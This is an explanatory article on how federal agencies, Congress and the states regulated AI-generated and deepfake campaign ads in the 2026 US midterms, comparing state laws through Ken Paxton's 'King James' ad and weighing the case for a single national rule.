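In a national poll that Scripps News and Talker Research released on 14 October 2026, 40% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, according to the first version of Rafferty's article, *Scripps News poll* (2026). An updated version later that morning gave 43%.

The figure shows how many voters think an AI ad fooled them. It misses the most successful deceptions, because someone who still believes a fake is real will answer no. It can also count too many people, since some may have been unsure about an ad for only a few seconds and others may have mistaken a genuine ad for an AI-made one.

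The poll is better evidence of distrust. If two in five voters think AI ads have tricked them, many will probably start to doubt real footage too, as Phelan's constituents doubted a real endorsement. The poll is much weaker evidence for a disclosure rule, because some of those voters may have learned that an ad was fake from its label.

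## National rules and the differences between states

In autumn 2026 no federal law required campaign ads to disclose their use of AI or specifically banned deceptive AI footage of a candidate. Federal law did require Paxton's campaign to identify itself as the sponsor of its paid ads, and he appeared at the end of "King James" to approve it. Texas law set the sponsorship rules for Patrick, who was running for a state office. The states made almost all the rules on AI ads, and those rules differed so much that the same video could be legal in one state and grounds for a lawsuit in another.

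### The FEC's ban on impersonation

The closest federal rule is the Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation." According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak, write or act for another candidate or a party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and nobody may raise money by falsely claiming to represent a candidate or party.

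In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC for a regulation clarifying that the ban applies to deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the request. On 19 September 2024 it declined to write a regulation and adopted an interpretive rule instead. Under that rule, the ban is "technology neutral", so a candidate who impersonates a rival with AI is treated like one who forges the rival's signature.

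The rule changed very little. The political consultants' association, AAPC, reports in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* that commissioners approved it 5 to 1, and that their chairman stressed it was non-binding guidance that prohibited nothing new. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* notes that the rule requires no extra disclaimers on ads. Most commissioners seemed to think they would need a new law from Congress to go further. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, disagreed, arguing in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the existing ban already covered deepfakes and accusing the FEC of preparing to "punt".

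Paxton approves the message on screen, so the ad doesn't pretend to come from Talarico's campaign, though Talarico could have argued that Paxton pretended to speak for him by making a synthetic Talarico recite damaging lines. The ban is better suited to something like a fake concession speech that one campaign posts as if its rival had released it. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign avoided the same problem in 2023. Dale recounts that it mixed fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci with real ones, without disclosing the use of AI, but posted them as its own material.

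The ban restricts outside groups even less, because the impersonation part applies only to candidates and their agents. That part would not cover the Senate Republican committee's March deepfake of Talarico or the ad showing him as a surgeon. The fundraising part applies to everyone, but only when they use the false claim to ask for money.

### The FCC's proposal

In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission voted 3 to 2 along party lines to propose a disclosure rule for radio and television stations that carry political ads. According to the law firm Pillsbury, stations would have had to ask advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to announce this immediately before or during the ad and record it in its public political file.

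The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, objected to the FCC's plan, although the FEC doubted that it could regulate AI ads itself. He warned that parts of the plan fell within the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction and could create "irreconcilable conflicts" between the agencies, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. The FCC replied that it had authority under the 1934 Communications Act and a 2002 campaign finance law, Newsday reported.

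Brendan Carr, who voted against the proposal, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and the commission is not known to have adopted it. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* that federal law did not yet regulate these ads. The proposal would have made little difference to "King James" because it covered broadcasting and the ad ran on X and YouTube.

### Bills in Congress

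Members of Congress have proposed both labels and a ban. In 2023 two Democrats, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would have required political ads to disclose AI-generated content. Neither chamber voted on it.

Klobuchar also worked with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Their bill would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could sue for damages or an injunction. Satire, parody and certain news coverage would be exempt. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024, along with a labeling bill from Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, but the full Senate passed neither. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025.

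That bill would have fit "King James" far better than the FEC's ban does. It covers federal candidates, has no 30-day window and would have let Talarico sue. Paxton would presumably have claimed the satire exemption, so a court would have faced much the same parody argument as under Texas law.

After the Republican committee released its Talarico deepfake in March 2026, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, called such videos "dangerous and wrong". In a post that Dale quoted, he said he wanted "protections not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted". That would take a broader law than an election rule, perhaps one that gives everyone some control over synthetic versions of themselves.

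Congress has passed one law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, but it deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent and would not apply to either September ad. According to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), Congress still had not set a standard for election deepfakes in August, and House Democrats planned to push a bill in 2027 if they regained power.

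### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republicans in Washington have also tried to limit what states can do about AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no specific exception for election rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision.

President Trump took another approach in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The order listed areas that the recommendation should leave to the states, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI. The list did not include elections, but the order allowed other areas to be added.

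An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the states' deepfake laws stayed in force. In May 2026 Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* warned that the administration and some congressional Republicans were still pressing for a federal law that would override state rules without replacing them with meaningful protections. No such law is known to have passed by early December.

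The Texas ban might survive a federal law aimed at state AI rules better than most state deepfake laws would, because its text doesn't mention AI and it also covers conventional editing. Such a federal law would more easily displace a statute that requires the words "AI-generated" on an ad.

### How state laws differ

Twenty-nine states had election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Axios reported. Courts had permanently blocked laws in two others, California and Hawaii. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives a total of 31 states that have enacted such laws.

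The figure of 29 depends on what counts as an election deepfake law. It leaves out California, although the state's AB 2355 requires political committees to label ads they generate or substantially alter with AI, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. The court rulings against two other California laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655, did not strike down AB 2355.

Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists new laws in Maine, Vermont, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana in the first half of 2026. Louisiana's governor had vetoed two bills in 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in 2025.

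According to Axios, Texas is one of only three states that ban political deepfakes, along with Minnesota and Maryland, and the other states with laws in effect require disclosure. MultiState counts Oregon as a fourth state with a ban, but Oregon's 2024 law only requires disclosure.

The laws also differ in other ways that would matter to a campaign:

- **Timing.** Most states with a time limit use the 90 days before an election. Colorado uses 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. Maryland's ban applies all year.
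- **State of mind.** Some states require proof of an intent to deceive, as Texas does. Others cover anyone who knew or should have known that the material was fake.
- **The label.** Some laws require one on any ad that uses AI, others only on deceptive material. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and when somebody used it.
- **Remedies.** In most states a candidate can sue the sponsor to get a deepfake taken down, according to Wiley's alert. In Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties across the country range from small fines to felony convictions and prison.

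Exemptions for satire are common. Some laws exempt it by name, while others cover only footage that a reasonable person would believe. The best-known campaign video for Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, showed him as Batman, and few of these laws would treat that as deceptive. Texas has no express exemption and relies on the intent requirement to protect satirists.

Most states also let news broadcasters show deepfakes in genuine reporting, but often require a disclaimer when a station doubts that footage is authentic. The Texas ban usually doesn't need this exemption, because a station that only reports on a deepfake didn't create it.

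Some rules depend on where a video appears. Wisconsin requires AI disclosure in campaign ads but not in social media content, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman there, used X's chatbot Grok to make a video of a woman who strongly resembled his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, ordering "peasants" to vote for her. Both September ads in Texas appeared on social media too, so a rule like Wisconsin's might not have covered them.

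California and Hawaii have turned to laws that are not specific to election deepfakes. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 3 August 2026, requires disclosure of AI-generated images. In July Hawaii banned deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. A consent rule would restrict campaigns much more than a labeling rule, because an opponent would rarely agree to appear.

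### Paxton's ad under other states' laws

"King James" came out 55 days before the election. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a candidate for state office released the same ad on the same day in each state. This avoids the question of whether federal law overrides state rules in a Senate race.

| State | Main rule | Without an AI label | With a clear AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ban on video made to deceive, within 30 days of an election | Legal, because it came out too early | Legal |
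| Kansas and Missouri | No AI disclosure rule | Legal | Legal |
| New York | Label on materially deceptive media | Illegal unless it is parody or satire | Legal |
| Michigan | Ban on deceptive media within 90 days, with an exception for labeled material | Open to prosecution or an injunction if the intent is proved | Legal |
| Minnesota | Ban on realistic deepfakes once absentee voting starts, 46 days before a general election | Legal, because it came out too early | Legal, for the same reason |

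Kansas and Missouri have no disclosure rules for AI ads. Higginbotham (2026) reports in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that such ads ran in races from the Kansas US Senate contest to a Missouri House seat. Missouri's Senate passed a deepfake bill in May 2026, but the bill failed the same month.

New York's statute, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, covers anyone who "knows or should know" that a communication is materially deceptive. The label on a video must be easy to read and no smaller than the other text on screen. Paxton's campaign used a label of about size 2.5 in January, so it would have needed a bigger one under this rule. Without a label, the campaign would have had to persuade election officials that the ad was satire.

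Michigan's statute is the most useful comparison with the Texas ban because it writes the narrow reading of "intent to deceive" into law, while Texas left the meaning of that phrase open. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, the accused must know that the media falsely represents someone and must intend to harm a candidate. The accused must also intend to change votes by making people believe that the person shown really did or said what the footage depicts. Both the harm and the deception must be reasonably likely, so a fake that would fool nobody is not an offense.

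Michigan's ban doesn't apply to ads that carry a disclaimer. Aric Nesbitt, a Republican who ran for governor, released three fully AI-generated attack ads in June 2026, all with the required disclaimers, Bridge Michigan reported. In one, the Statue of Liberty came to life and seemed to crush two Democrats.

Minnesota's ban applies with or without a label, but the ad came out too early to be covered. A 2024 amendment replaced the original 90-day window before a general election with one that opens when absentee voting starts, which in 2026 was 18 September. If the campaign had posted the ad again after that date, it would have risked prosecution, and the person shown could have asked a court for an injunction. The sponsor's best defense would be that no reasonable person would believe the ad. A large enough label might support that argument but would not be a defense in itself.

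### Ads without the labels they needed

A disclosure law works only if campaigns follow it, and in 2026 some apparently did not. The Associated Press investigated in September, and its main example came from New York. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second ad in which AI-generated versions of Zohran Mamdani, New York City's mayor, and Kathy Hochul, the state's Democratic governor, walk through a park, introduce themselves and have a conversation that makes them look bad.

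The ad came from Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent. A required notice that his campaign paid for it stays on screen in small text throughout, but nothing mentions AI. The campaign therefore had room for an AI label too.

New York's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's AI ads. The party's chairman, Jay Jacobs, also objected that public matching funds were helping pay for them, and the board declined to comment, Newsday reported. Blakeman's side has called the disputed material satire, which New York's law exempts. No ruling on the complaint is known.

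Blakeman's campaign had labeled a less deceptive video in the spring. According to City & State (2026), the video showed Hochul and Mamdani in the style of the cartoon *South Park*, and the campaign denied that it broke the law but added an AI disclaimer after a reporter asked. The park ad needed a label more because its figures were lifelike, whereas hardly anyone would mistake a cartoon for real footage.

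A Democrat's video raised the issue too. The Washington Examiner reported that Blake Gendebien, a candidate for Congress in New York, may have broken the same law with a video about possible Republican candidates for governor. In Oregon, state election officials questioned a former candidate named Lockwood about AI videos on his campaign's Facebook page. OPB (2026) reported that he seemed ready to argue that the videos were too outrageous for anyone to mistake for real life. Patrick's spokesman made nearly the same argument in Texas, so a disclosure law with an exemption for satire doesn't avoid disputes about parody.

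National figures suggest that unlabeled AI ads were normal. More than 70% of AI campaign videos in one October report had no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Many of those videos may have been legal, because about 20 states had no disclosure rule and others exempt satire. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, political scientists Ridout and Franz (2026) blamed the patchwork of state laws for many missing labels. The Blakeman ad suggests that weak enforcement is also part of the problem.

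### Should there be one national rule?

The practical case for a national rule is that online ads cross state lines. A voter in Kansas can watch the same post on X as a voter in New York, and a consultancy that works in both states has to check each one's rules on timing, text size and exemptions. Some people in the campaign business also want a common standard. Greenwood (2026) points out in *The AI Election Ad Surge* that campaigns now produce more versions of their ads for more screens, and do so very quickly. Checking every version against dozens of state laws is expensive, particularly for a small campaign.

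Congress could also settle the legal doubts about federal races. Federal law might preempt state rules for Senate candidates, and Texas exempts federal candidates from its ban. A federal statute could cover Paxton's ad directly and avoid the preemption question.

Trust in real footage is another reason. Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about AI footage duping people. A national labeling rule would help with this only if nearly every campaign obeyed it, and compliance with the state rules seems to have been poor in 2026.

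Opponents of a national rule object first that it would restrict political speech in every state at once. The California and Hawaii rulings suggest that many versions of such a rule would violate the First Amendment. If the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that had replaced the states' laws, voters across the country could lose protection. When states have different laws, judges can reject one design and leave others in place, and legislators can learn from the results.

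A weak federal rule could also displace stronger state ones. Public Citizen supports federal action on deepfakes but wants Congress to protect the states' authority to regulate AI. Congress could do both by setting a minimum standard and letting states add to it, though campaigns would still have to follow different rules in different states.

A national rule might not have covered Patrick's ad either. Congress has broad power over federal elections but much less over races for state office, and the main federal bills focus on federal candidates. A federal label requirement for Senate and House races would have filled the clearest gap in Texas law, the exemption for candidates like Paxton. Texas legislators would still have had to decide what rules apply to candidates for lieutenant governor.
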